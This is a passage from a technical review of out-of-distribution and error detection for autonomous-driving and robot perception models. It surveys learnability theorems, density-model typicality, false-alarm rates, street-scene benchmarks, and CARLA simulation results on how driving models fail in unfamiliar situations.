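Cai and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, applied conformal methods to driving. They acknowledge that the inputs are correlated in time and not exchangeable, and that judging a single input tends to produce many false alarms. Their detectors therefore combine several p-values. One uses an autoencoder to generate several images similar to the current frame and computes a p-value for each, while another uses a sliding window of successive frames. In a driving simulator, they added rain that could corrupt an emergency braking system's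 distance estimates. Detection took less than a second, with very few false alarms. This result is encouraging, but the counting proof doesn't cover it, because neither images generated from one frame nor neighbouring frames are independent evidence.

### When detection can be learned

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a better method could also limit misses using familiar data alone. It applies the theory that statisticians use to establish when a classifier can learn from examples. The details below come from the extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024).

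The mathematical definition of learnable detection starts with a collection of possible worlds. Each world pairs one distribution of familiar inputs with one distribution of unfamiliar inputs, and the learner receives examples of only the familiar ones. Detection is learnable if a single method, given enough examples, gets its error arbitrarily close to that of the best available detector in every world in the collection. The number of examples it needs must not depend on which world is the real one. The error is an average over a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, in proportions the learner doesn't know.

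Detection is not learnable if the collection contains every conceivable world, because some inputs can come from either the familiar or the unfamiliar distribution. Suppose 10% of familiar images and 50% of unfamiliar images show the same kind of light fog, and let α be the share of unfamiliar images in operation. A detector that rejects the foggy images makes errors on 0.1(1 − α) of all images, and one that accepts them makes errors on 0.5α. Rejecting is better when α is above 1/6, and accepting is better below that. Familiar images contain no information about α, so a detector cannot learn which option is better from any number of them.

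Removing the overlap isn't enough. Suppose a training set contains bright days and dark nights but no dusk. Dusk may be an ordinary condition that the sample happened to miss, or it may be truly unfamiliar, and the same training set fits both worlds. Fang and colleagues prove that detection remains unlearnable without overlap under three conditions:

- The family of detectors has limited flexibility. (Formally, it has a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way.)
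- For every input, at least one detector in the family would reject it.
- There is no limit on how many inputs a detector in the family can accept.

Neural networks of a fixed size generally meet these conditions if their inputs can vary continuously.

On the positive side, a large enough network can learn detection if there is no overlap and the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet the second condition, but this helps little in practice. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 brightness levels can take more than 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ forms, and an obvious way to learn in this setting is to accept only inputs that have already appeared.

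A more useful condition is that every unfamiliar input is at least some distance τ from every familiar one. Fang and colleagues show that if the inputs also lie in a bounded region, nearest-neighbour detection works given enough data. They do not establish when an algorithm can detect unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble familiar ones, and they conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

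*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the definition by letting the required number of examples depend on the real world. The learner eventually stops with a good detector, but nobody can say in advance how much data it will need. The paper proves that the absence of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is still not sufficient, which disproves a conjecture of Fang and colleagues. A gap of width τ between them is sufficient, because the learner can safely accept everything within τ of a training example when no unfamiliar input can be that close. If the familiar region also has a known maximum size, engineers can set the number of examples beforehand.

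That number may be enormous. If τ is about a tenth of the region's width, ten features give roughly ten billion small cells to cover, and networks use hundreds of features. In driving, the gap itself is also doubtful, because fog and dusk develop gradually and often leave no empty space between familiar and unfamiliar conditions. These theorems concern the worst world in each collection, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do better because real data are more orderly. A good detector for a particular road network may still exist, but the theorems rule out proving its quality from familiar data alone, without assumptions about unfamiliar data.

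### Dense is not the same as typical

In high dimensions, the point of greatest density can be one that practically never occurs. This is a problem for using density models to find the boundary, although they seem like a natural choice because they estimate how common each input is.

A standard Gaussian with 1,000 dimensions is densest at its centre, since its density at distance r is proportional to exp(−r²/2). But each of the 1,000 coordinates of a random sample has an average squared value of 1, so the squared distance from the centre averages 1,000 and the distance itself is about √1000, or 31.6. Almost every sample lies between 29 and 34 from the centre. The density at 31.6 is about 10²¹⁷ times lower than at the centre, but volume grows so fast with distance that nearly all the probability is in that range. Statisticians call this shell the typical set.

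*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image. The grey image has the highest density, so a score of −log p(x) rates it as the most familiar input of all, yet no sample from the model looks plain grey. If a vehicle's density model behaved the same way, a covered camera lens could pass as an ordinary view.

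Trained models show a similar pattern. A normalising flow trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles assigned a higher density to photographs of house numbers than to its training images, although the images it generated never looked like house numbers. A model trained on pictures of clothing assigned a completely black image the highest density of any input researchers tried.

Nalisnick and colleagues propose raising an alarm when the density is unusually high as well as when it is unusually low. For a batch of M inputs, they compute

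| (1/M) Σₘ −log p(xₘ) − H |

The test uses the average of −log p over the training data as H, and sets its alarm threshold by repeatedly drawing batches from held-out familiar data. In the Gaussian example with M = 1, the centre gets a score of 500 and a typical sample gets a score near zero. The test detected several of the data sets that plain density had failed to detect, but its success varied widely between generative models. It also can't detect unfamiliar inputs that all fall inside the model's typical set.

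Researchers disagree about whether typicality explains the failures. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) argues that the idea is hard to extend beyond simple distributions, such as those with independent coordinates. Fang and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2021), who reject the explanation as implausible and argue that small errors in estimating the density are enough to cause such failures.

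Another difficulty, which Li and colleagues emphasise, is that density depends on how engineers choose to measure the input. Suppose brightness x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that every value has the same density. If the engineers record y = x² instead, the density becomes 1/(2√y). A dark image with x = 0.1 now has nine times the density of a bright one with x = 0.9, although the images have not changed.

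### Whether detectors measure the wrong thing

By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is unfamiliar depends on the ratio p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar). Changing the units doesn't affect this ratio, but a density model estimates only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with familiar inputs from a Gaussian centred on 0 and unfamiliar inputs from a Gaussian centred on 2, both with variance 1. A density model that matches the familiar data exactly achieves an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, achieves about 0.92 because it assigns lower density to higher values, and the unfamiliar inputs tend to be higher. If they had tended to be lower, the same model would have done worse than guessing.

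Li and colleagues similarly argue that classifier-based scores, which measure how unusual an input's features are or how uncertain its class is, do not give the probability that the input came from a different distribution than the training data. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to learn the features that separate dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

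To find out whether a better formula could help, Li and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on labelled features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, information that no real detector has. On their hardest test set, its AUROC was still more than 5 points short of perfect, even with features from a very large pretrained vision model. They call this shortfall irreducible, although a more flexible classifier might reduce it. Real detectors did worse than this classifier, partly because they can't identify which features matter. When the researchers used unfamiliar images to choose the best features, the Mahalanobis score improved by more than 10 points on average, but features chosen for one collection of unfamiliar images worked less well on others.

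Ordinary photographs that contain several objects made the classifiers unsure, and uncertainty scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones, on average across 14 models.

The usual remedies don't remove the problem:

- Ensembles and related methods measure disagreement that shrinks as the familiar data grow, but unfamiliar inputs don't become rarer just because developers collected more familiar ones.
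- Training a network to be unsure about a collection of unrelated images cost it more than 10% in accuracy on altered versions of its familiar images, which is exactly where a vehicle's model should keep working.
- An extra "anything else" class helps only with things that resemble its training examples. A network that learned keyboards, porcupines and an "else" class of cups and skyscrapers put bottles and cans in "else", but had trouble with hamsters and mice.

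The best reply is that a vehicle only needs a warning when its main model is likely to fail, wherever the input came from, so an imperfect score may be worth having if it detects some failures with few resources. Developers can also name many of the relevant changes in advance, such as night, rain or a new city, and choose features that respond to them. Li and colleagues accept that an extra class can work when its examples are representative, and that pretraining on many classes generally helps. But they cite autonomous driving as a case where the unfamiliar inputs differ every time. The strength of the reply depends on how many dangerous situations developers can anticipate.

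A mathematical guarantee cannot make up for a detector whose features have lost the relevant information. If the main model confidently mistakes a dog for a cat because the two have the same features, the detector will also fail to flag the error.

### A guarantee based on performance

*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) had already presented a detector based on the robot's performance. The paper treats a new set of environments as out-of-distribution only if the robot's average cost is higher there than on the training distribution. The cost ranges from 0 to 1. For a robot arm, it is 0 if the arm lifts the object and 1 if it doesn't.

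The PAC-Bayes bound used during training (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") gives an upper limit B on the average cost over the whole training distribution, including environments the robot has not yet encountered. B equals the average cost in the training environments plus a penalty, which shrinks as the number of environments grows and increases with how far training has moved the robot's control model from its starting point. The limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

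The robot then tries n new environments and records its average cost, C. The detector raises an alarm if

C − √(ln(1/δ′) / 2n) − B > 0

The square root allows for bad luck in a small number of trials, and the chance of a false alarm is at most δ + δ′. For an arm that had learned to grasp mugs, B was 0.1 with δ = 0.01. With δ′ = 0.04 and ten grasps, the allowance for luck is about 0.40, so an alarm requires a failure rate above 0.50, or at least six failures in ten.

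When the researchers replaced the mugs with bowls, the detector raised an alarm after four attempts in simulation and three on a real arm. The formula assumes that engineers fix n beforehand, so a robot that checks after every grasp has more chances to raise a false alarm.

This method can also limit misses, because a similar calculation can show that the new environments are no harder than the old ones. Showing this takes far more evidence than justifying an alarm. With the mug figures and the same error allowances, the arm would need at least 161 grasps without a failure. If neither calculation is conclusive, the verdict is "unknown".

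Farid and colleagues also tested a drone that avoids obstacles, and compared their detectors with softmax and logit scores. The older scores responded to changes that didn't affect the flight, while the cost-based detectors did not. The drone's cost rose as it passed closer to an obstacle, so near misses counted as evidence. Still, the robot has to attempt the task before anyone can measure the cost, and the guarantee requires the new environments to be independent draws from one distribution. The method suits an operator who wants to know whether a new warehouse or city is harder than the old one, but it can't warn a car about a pedestrian in front of it.

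### Rare dangers and frequent checks

Even a valid false-alarm rate can be far too high for a vehicle, because dangerous mismatches are rare and checks are frequent. If a car meets one dangerous mismatch per 10,000 km, travels at 36 km/h (10 metres a second) and runs its detector once a second, it makes a million checks per dangerous mismatch. A false-alarm rate of 5% then produces 50,000 false alarms per dangerous mismatch, or three a minute. Even if the detector catches every dangerous mismatch, only about one alarm in 50,000 is real.

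Reducing false alarms to one per dangerous event requires a false-alarm rate of one in a million. Conformal calibration could guarantee that rate only with at least 999,999 exchangeable calibration cases, because the smallest p-value it can produce from n cases is 1/(n + 1). A detector's AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how rare dangerous events are.

Correlation between frames doesn't change the expected number of false positives among the million checks, but changes how they group. If the 50,000 come in runs of 20, a passenger experiences 2,500 episodes, or one every 400 seconds.

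A time window can cut the number much further. Suppose the car divides its checks into separate five-second windows and raises an alarm only if all five checks in a window are positive. A million checks make 200,000 windows, and the number of false alarms then depends almost entirely on how strongly the errors are correlated:

| How false positives follow one another | Chance that all five checks are positive | False alarms per dangerous event |
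|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.00003% | 0.06 |
| After one, the next check is positive 90% of the time | 3.3% | About 6,600 |
| All five checks always agree | 5% | 10,000 |

Real errors are likely to be strongly correlated, because a strange shadow or a wet lens lasts for many frames. An engineer who assumes the errors are independent would expect about one false alarm per 160,000 km, when the true figure could be thousands per 10,000 km. Waiting for the fifth check also uses four seconds of lead time, or 40 metres of road.

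Calibrating on whole trips changes the count again. If the 10,000 km consist of 1,000 trips of 10 km each, a 5% false-alarm rate per trip means about 50 trips with a false alarm for each dangerous event. Passengers might accept 50 brief slowdowns, but 50 unnecessary stops in a traffic lane could create more danger than the detector prevents.

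## Evidence from recorded data

Nobody can calculate in advance how many false alarms and misses a detector will produce on the road, so engineers measure them, usually starting with recordings because they are the cheapest to test on. They run the detector over stored frames, record each frame's score, and check whether the high scores fall on the frames that should have triggered an alarm.

In some tests, the detector should raise an alarm on frames from a shifted condition, such as fog or another country, while in others it should do so on frames the main model handled wrongly. Testing for shifted conditions requires only a record of where each frame came from. Testing for errors also requires the main model's output and the right answer for every frame.

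### Measuring how well scores separate frames

AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random bad frame above a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose four bad frames score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five good frames score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The bad frame scores higher in 17 of the 20 possible pairs of a bad frame and a good one, so the AUROC is 17/20, or 0.85.

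AUROC requires no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but it gives little indication of how often a vehicle would stop. The false-alarm rate at 95% detection is more informative. Engineers lower the threshold until the detector catches at least 95% of the bad frames, then count the good frames that also trigger an alarm. With only four bad frames, the detector has to catch all four, so the threshold drops to 0.3. Two of the five good frames score above that, a false-alarm rate of 40%.

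Some papers instead set the threshold so that 95% of good frames pass, then count the bad frames that also pass. In the example, all five good frames have to pass, so the threshold rises above 0.7. The bad frames at 0.6 and 0.3 then pass too, which is a miss rate of 50%. Papers use the abbreviation FPR95 for both this miss rate and the false-alarm rate, and lower is better for both.

Average precision is the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over many thresholds. Random scores give an average precision close to the share of bad frames in the test. A value of 0.45 is therefore poor if half the frames are bad but fairly good if only 15% are.

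Images of the same place, like neighbouring frames from one drive, add little independent evidence, so all these figures can look more certain than they are. Dario and colleagues used 1,458 validation images, but these showed only five runways.

### Pretrained vision models on street scenes

Keser and colleagues presented a large test of shifted conditions at the British Machine Vision Conference (BMVC) in November 2025. The familiar images came from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from mostly German cities. The detectors learned from its training images, and then had to separate its validation images from several unfamiliar sets:

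- real obstacles on the road, photographed in conditions similar to those in Cityscapes
- Cityscapes scenes into which an image generator had painted new objects
- artificial fog, rain and lens flare, and real fog, night, rain and snow
- street scenes from India, where both the objects and the surroundings differ

Keser and colleagues tested 19 versions of four pretrained vision models, each with five ways of scoring the embeddings. They compared these with seven older detectors that relied on a segmentation network, which labels every pixel of a street image. The table shows the AUROC of some of the detectors on four of the tests.

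| Detector | Real obstacles | Painted objects | Dense artificial fog | Artificial rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO with a normalising flow | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Similar network trained on ImageNet, with a flow | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| GradNorm | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Entropy of the output | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
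| Energy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The network trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled everyday photographs, did nearly as well as Grounding DINO on rain but much worse on painted objects. When 95% of familiar images passed, it missed 53% of the painted-object images, while Grounding DINO missed 2%. Broader pretraining therefore seems to help most with new objects. GradNorm, which measures how strongly an image affects the network's gradients, was excellent on fog and rain but worse than guessing on painted objects. A developer who tested it only on weather would greatly overestimate what it can detect.

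The simple output scores did poorly here, although Li and colleagues note that these scores remain highly competitive on standard collections of photographs. Results from classifying photographs are evidently a poor predictor of performance on street scenes.

Part of Grounding DINO's lead may come from its larger, more modern network. When Keser and colleagues used a version of CLIP with the same basic design as the segmentation network, a Gaussian mixture reached 0.90 on real obstacles but only 0.85 on dense fog, well below GradNorm's 0.98. The best versions highlighted in the published tables were also chosen after the tests, from 95 combinations of model and score. A developer has to choose a combination before knowing what the vehicle will meet, so should expect somewhat worse results.

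A detector can have the same AUROC on two sets of images but miss a much larger share of one than the other. The largest CLIP network in the test, again with a Gaussian mixture, had an AUROC of 0.94 on both real obstacles and painted objects. With a threshold that passed 95% of familiar images, it missed 23% of the real-obstacle images and 53% of the painted ones.

Grounding DINO with a flow missed none of the images with dense artificial fog but 36% of those with thin fog. Some of these misses may be harmless, because thin fog may hardly affect the segmentation network. A test that labels every foggy image as bad counts harmless and dangerous misses the same way.

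Several detectors flagged every Indian image at the usual threshold. On an Indian road, such a detector would raise an alarm at every frame. The alarms would indicate that the car was in a country not covered by its training data, but not which frames the segmentation network was handling badly.

Keser and colleagues therefore tested whether the scores could rank the Indian images. They measured the segmentation network's accuracy by the overlap between its regions and the true ones, as a percentage of their combined area, averaged over classes. The overlap was 43.6% on all the images and 49.4% on the quarter that the detector scored as most familiar. Two other segmentation networks improved by 4 to 5 percentage points. This is good evidence that the score carries some information about errors, since accuracy on a random quarter would have been roughly the same as on all the images. But the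 gain came from discarding three quarters of the images, and the network still made many mistakes on the remaining quarter.

The ranking of detector families also depends on the features they use. In an April 2026 comparison of nine common detectors on simulated and real driving images, with artificial weather and deliberate tampering, distance-based detectors were the most consistent and density-based ones were nearly as consistent. Results varied more from test to test for detectors that reconstruct the image and for those built on generative adversarial networks (pairs of networks in which one generates images and the other is trained to detect them). But one distance-based detector, nearest-neighbour distance, did badly in the BMVC test, where it used the segmentation network's own features.

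### Internal features and simpler alternatives

The September 2026 audit by Advani and colleagues examined two driving models, using errors as labels. For each model, they tested whether unusual internal features marked errors, whether a supervised predictor using the same features did better, and whether those features added anything to information available outside the model.

Researchers tested LaneSegNet, the lane-mapping network, on 4,439 frames that they had not used to build the detectors or choose thresholds. The average gap between predicted and real lanes was 0.50 metres, and any larger gap counted as a failure.

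| Information used | Method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Camera features, averaged over each image | Novelty | 0.636 |
| Camera features from the road area | Novelty | 0.679 |
| LaneSegNet's internal view from above | Novelty | 0.729 |
| Camera features and view from above | Supervised predictor | 0.780 |
| The lanes LaneSegNet drew | Supervised predictor | 0.825 |
| All of these together | Supervised predictor | 0.811 |

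The novelty scores from Gaussian mixtures ranked failures better than chance. Supervised predictors did better, and the best one used only the finished lanes, described by 167 numbers. These included the lanes' length, curvature and smoothness, the network's confidence, and whether two lanes nearly coincided. An implausible bend in a lane is a visible sign of an error, so a predictor can detect it without access to the network.

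Adding the internal features lowered the AUROC by 0.0135 in the main run. Advani and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole groups of related frames 2,000 times, and the 95% interval ran from a loss of 0.035 to a gain of 0.008. Over five training runs with different random starting points, the AUROC rose by 0.006 on average, with an interval from −0.016 to 0.027. A large benefit is unlikely given these intervals, though the internal features could still help slightly.

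They also combined the scores of two separate predictors instead of combining their inputs. When this combination rejected the riskiest 20% of frames, 32.78% of the remaining frames were failures. The predictor that used only the lanes left 32.86%, a difference too small for an operator to notice.

For VAD, the path-planning network, the outside information (motion, driving command and planned path) came to only 24 numbers, against 512 for the internal planning features. Advani and colleagues trained predictors for several kinds of failure:

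| Failure | Internal features | Outside information | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2 m from the human's path on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| The same, or a collision that the human's path avoids | 0.844 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| More than 1 m to the side after three seconds | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Final direction more than 10 degrees off | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Less than 1 m from another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | not reported |
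| New contact with the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

In the second row, the internal features reached 0.844, compared with 0.753 for vehicle motion and the command, and 0.815 for the planned path and the command. The outside information gave a higher score than the internal features only when the predictor received the motion and the path together. A researcher who had tested the motion and the path only separately could have reported that internal access was necessary.

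To test internal features fairly, developers should therefore build the best predictor they can without them, then add the features and compare the two versions on the same frames.

Novelty scores were almost useless for detecting VAD's failures. For the failures in the second row, the AUROC was 0.500 with features from the front camera and only 0.526 with features from the overhead view. These results count against using novelty alone to detect planning errors. But, as with LaneSegNet, the test frames came from the same data set as the training frames, so there may have been little mismatch to detect.

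The experiment provides only limited evidence about safety. VAD counts as failing when it departs from one human driver's path, although another path may be just as safe. Vehicle motion is also unusually informative in nuScenes, the data set used. Advani and colleagues cite earlier work in which a planner that used little more than the car's own motion performed competitively on the same recordings. Every predictor was weaker on the two physical kinds of failure, near approaches and boundary contact. Near approaches occurred in 12.8% of frames, and the best predictor of them had an average precision of only about 0.23.

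The LaneSegNet result also held at cut-offs other than 0.5 metres. Raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.75 metres reduced the share of failing frames from 80% to 14%, but the internal predictor's AUROC stayed between 0.70 and 0.78. However, all of these are errors on stored logs, and none of the frames shows a crash caused by VAD or LaneSegNet.

### Scoring detectors on errors

In 2022, Guérin and colleagues made the general case for error labels. They argued that detecting unfamiliar inputs was only a proxy for detecting errors, and they tested how good a proxy it was. Earlier researchers had sometimes measured both unfamiliar inputs and errors, but treated them as separate problems.

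The experiments used three collections of small photographs, each paired with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three sets contained unknown classes, three contained images that were brighter, blurred or coarser, and three contained adversarial attacks, small changes designed to fool a network. Testing two networks on each pairing gave 54 scenarios.

The simulated perfect mismatch detector missed many of the networks' errors and also raised unnecessary alarms. Every alarm on unknown classes was correct, because a network can't be right about a class for which it has no label. On altered images, a large share of the alarms were for photographs that the network had classified correctly.

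They then compared six real detectors in pairs, using a statistical test based on which detector did better in each scenario. The rankings differed depending on whether the target was unfamiliar images or errors. The Outside-the-Box detector, which draws boxes around the feature values of familiar images and raises an alarm at anything outside them, was clearly the best at catching errors but had no clear lead at catching unfamiliar images. A team that chose its detector from the usual benchmark could have passed over the one that caught the most errors.

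Guérin and colleagues gave most of the detectors the threshold that worked best on the test data. No operator could know that threshold, so the results overstate how well those detectors would perform in practice. The conclusion that the two targets can produce different rankings doesn't depend on this choice of threshold.

The study also produced a small improvement that takes almost no extra effort. Developers usually fit a detector to all the training images, including those that the main model gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues removed the misclassified images before fitting a simple box detector. The detector then caught an average of 77% of errors, up from 75%, and the share of its alarms that were correct stayed at about 68%.

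Later work has adopted error labels. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose alarm thresholds, defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, wherever the input came from. But *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, notes that errors are harder to define outside classification. A network that predicts a steering angle is always off by some amount, so somebody has to decide how large an error counts as a failure, and the VAD results show how much can depend on that decision.

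No detector is best at detecting every kind of change. *Monitizer* (2024), which presents a tool for designing and comparing detectors, ranked several of them on networks that read handwritten digits. The unfamiliar images had added noise, higher contrast, inverted colours or a rotation, or came from a similar data set of other characters. The rankings for these different changes had very little in common, and tuning a detector for one kind of change also affected its performance on others. Error labels don't solve this problem, because the test still contains only the changes that somebody thought to include.

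Dario and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the 2022 study, found a further problem when they altered their runway images. On unaltered images, their check on the main model's internal values caught about as many errors as the image-property check, with fewer than half the false alarms. The table shows the results at the strongest level of each alteration, as percentages of all images.

| Alteration | Model made an error | Property check: errors caught | Property check: false alarms | Internal check: errors caught | Internal check: false alarms |
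|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 60.5 | 60.5 | 39.5 | 20.4 | 9.8 |
| Defocus blur | 61.6 | 61.6 | 38.4 | 13.0 | 15.4 |
| Fog | 29.3 | 28.1 | 66.6 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Frosted blur | 40.7 | 28.4 | 43.3 | 8.3 | 10.4 |
| Noise | 81.6 | 81.6 | 18.4 | 4.7 | 8.5 |

Under heavy noise, the main model failed on four images in five, and the internal check caught only about 6% of those failures. Dario and colleagues suggest that the alterations disturb the internal values the check depends on. The property check rejected every image, which may be acceptable when most predictions are wrong. In dense fog, it rejected about 95% of images, although the model was right on 71% of all images.

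They solve this by running the property check first to remove plainly abnormal images, then leaving subtler decisions to the internal check. The results support measuring errors as the final test, as Guérin and colleagues recommended, but not dropping checks for unfamiliar inputs, because a monitor that works well on ordinary errors may stop working when the input changes enough to disturb the main model.

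### Finding data and choosing tests before release

A detector that stops a car too often may still be useful for choosing recorded frames to review, where a false alarm wastes only a few seconds of a reviewer's time. For this use, it should be compared with choosing frames at random.

Mismatch detection could reduce the number of frames people must review to find gaps in the training data. In the BMVC test, Grounding DINO with a flow flagged 84% of images with real obstacles and 5% of familiar images. If a fleet returned 100,000 frames, 100 of which showed obstacles missing from the training data, the detector would at those rates flag 84 of the obstacle frames and about 5,000 ordinary ones. A reviewer would then find an obstacle in about one of every 60 flagged frames. With random selection, the reviewer would find one in about every 1,000 frames and would have to review about 84,000 frames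 to find 84 obstacles.

Even a detector that caught only 65 of the 100 would find one obstacle in every 78 flagged frames. These are estimates from a benchmark, and a real fleet would also send back harmless oddities that take up the reviewer's time. Still, the advantage over random selection is large enough that it would remain even if performance dropped considerably.

Engineers can find some gaps without a learned detector by counting the recordings for each condition in the ODD, but only if those conditions were recorded too. The runway images that Dario and colleagues used came with the aircraft's position and an estimated time of day, but no information about weather or lighting. Engineers could therefore find a shortage of steep approaches by counting, but to find a shortage of hazy ones they would need to score each image for haze.

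If a model fails its safety tests, Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers collect more data or revise the requirements. A mismatch score can make the data collection more targeted.

Labelling frames by hand is expensive, so developers also have to choose which ones to label. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (2022) uses a density model to make this choice. The system takes features of each object, such as a vehicle, from a pretrained model and uses a normalising flow to estimate how common they are. It then combines the scores along the object's track, which is the series of frames where it appears. People label the rarest tracks, and a large automatic labeller handles the rest before developers retrain the model. The experiments compare this method with alternatives that include random selection.

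The paper distinguishes rare objects from hard ones. An oddly shaped lorry may be easy to recognise once a model has learned from a few examples, but a pedestrian almost completely hidden behind a post remains ambiguous however many labels developers buy. A score based on the main model's uncertainty tends to select both kinds of object, while a density score is meant to select the rare ones.

Methods that select unusual frames for labeling need to be compared with random selection, because almost any extra labels improve a model. Random selection also preserves the natural mix of conditions. If developers label only the strangest frames, the training data will contain too many of them, causing the kind of label shift that affects inspection robots trained mostly on faulty parts. A sensible labeling budget probably includes both randomly selected and unusual frames.

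The recorded evidence for using novelty to rank tests is mixed. Novelty helped with LaneSegNet, where the detector that used the view from above flagged 16% of frames. The average lane error on those frames was 0.66 metres, against 0.50 metres for a random sample. A tester who could examine only one frame in six would therefore see errors about a third larger by using the score than by sampling at random.

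The benefit was smaller on the Indian roads. The accuracy for each quarter of the images can be estimated from the published accuracies for the most familiar quarter, half and three quarters. From most to least familiar, the estimates are about 49%, 44%, 40% and 40%. They are rough because the overlap measure is not a simple average over images. A tester who picked the least familiar quarter would find accuracy only 3 or 4 percentage points lower than on a random sample, and no lower than on the next least familiar quarter.

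For VAD, ranking by novelty was no better than random selection, but a supervised failure predictor was much better. When Advani and colleagues set aside the 20% of frames with the highest risk scores from the outside information, the failure rate among the rest fell from 31.4% to 17.1%. About 89% of the frames they set aside must therefore have been failures, compared with 31.4% in a random sample.

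A failure predictor is likely to find more failures of the kinds people have already labelled, while novelty scores can find other kinds, along with many harmless oddities. Testers who rank data by either method also need a random sample, because tests chosen to contain failures can't show how often the model fails in ordinary use.

### What happens after an alarm

In a recording, the next frame is the same whether or not the detector raised an alarm. Suppose a recorded car travels at 50 km/h, and an alarm would have made it brake at 3 metres per second squared. After three seconds of braking, it would be 13.5 metres behind its recorded position. The recording contains no images from that position at that moment, and it can't show whether the driver behind would have stopped in time.

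Engineers can still measure how long before an error the score rose. They can't tell from the log whether the fallback would have responded well in that time, or whether braking would have caused another collision. AUROC also counts a false alarm on an empty road the same as one in dense traffic.

Recordings also do not show how errors build up. VAD planned from positions that a human driver had reached, so a plan that drifted towards the kerb had no effect on the next frame. In operation, the car would follow part of that plan and then plan again from a worse position, perhaps one unlike anything in the training data. The next plan could also correct the error before it matters. Advani and colleagues accept that collisions, near approaches and boundary contacts in their data are only proxies for safety. Measuring an alarm's effect requires a closed-loop test, in which the system's actions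 affect its later inputs.

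## Evidence from driving simulation

In a simulator, unlike in a recording, the car's braking and steering change what it encounters next, so a test can show whether an alarm prevents a crash. Engineers can also create situations that would be too dangerous on a public road. Much of this research uses CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that includes towns, traffic and sensors.

### How much driving models lose in unfamiliar situations

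CARLA tests often reuse the situations on which the models trained, so a model can score well by memorising them. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) presents 100 pairs of short routes designed to measure how much of that performance remains when the situation changes. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA situation. The other has the same location, road layout and traffic, with one deliberate change, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian or an unfamiliar object blocking the lane. The difference in results between the two routes therefore measures the effect of that change.

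Seven learned models drove the routes. A model succeeded on a route if it finished without a crash or another serious infraction. On average, the success rate fell from about 63% on familiar routes to 48% on shifted ones, a relative drop of 22.8%. All seven models did worse, with relative drops from 11.5% to 31.8%.

PlanT 2.0, a planner that receives the exact positions of surrounding objects from the simulator instead of camera images, had the largest drop. It succeeded on 85% of familiar routes, more than any other learned model, but on only 58% of shifted ones. Exact object positions therefore don't solve the problem, because a planner may never have learned how to respond to those objects.

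A rule-based driver with access to the simulator's ground truth barely declined, from 97.0% to 95.3%, but Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules to cover the new situations. The result shows that a car could complete the routes. It is little evidence of how rules would cope with situations nobody anticipated.

### Which changes cause the failures

The size of the loss depended on what the change required the car to do. The table shows averages for the four strongest learned models. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the success rate and a driving score, which is the share of the route completed, reduced by penalties for infractions.

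| Kind of change | Example | Average loss of combined score |
|---|---|---|
| The car needs a new behaviour | Trucks block the whole road, so it must stop and wait | 53.6% |
| The car must steer around something new | An unfamiliar object stands in the lane | 33.6% |
| The car must slow or stop for something new | An animal crosses instead of a pedestrian | 7.2% |
| The car should ignore the change | A traffic cone stands in the next lane | Small |

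In the most extreme situation, a large wall stood across the road, and all four models fell from a combined score of about 100 to 0. Most of the walls carried a full-size picture of a road. SimLingo, which drives from a single camera, planned a path along the printed road and identified a car in the picture. TransFuser++ also uses lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, but it didn't react to the wall either.

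Other failures happened even though the model had the right information. On a blocked road, TransFuser++ detected the vehicle in front but still planned to drive at full speed. At one set of roadworks, PlanT 2.0's score fell from perfect to zero when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign in place. The model had apparently learned to change lanes for cones rather than for obstacles.

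Some of these cases would be difficult for a mismatch detector. Roadworks without cones may look more ordinary than roadworks with them, and a realistic picture of a road may closely resemble the training images. But three of the four models still stopped correctly when snow or stickers covered part of a stop sign, so an alarm there would have been false. Gerstenecker and colleagues did not test detectors, but their routes would suit such a test because they show which changes cause failures and which don't.

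### Warning of a crash

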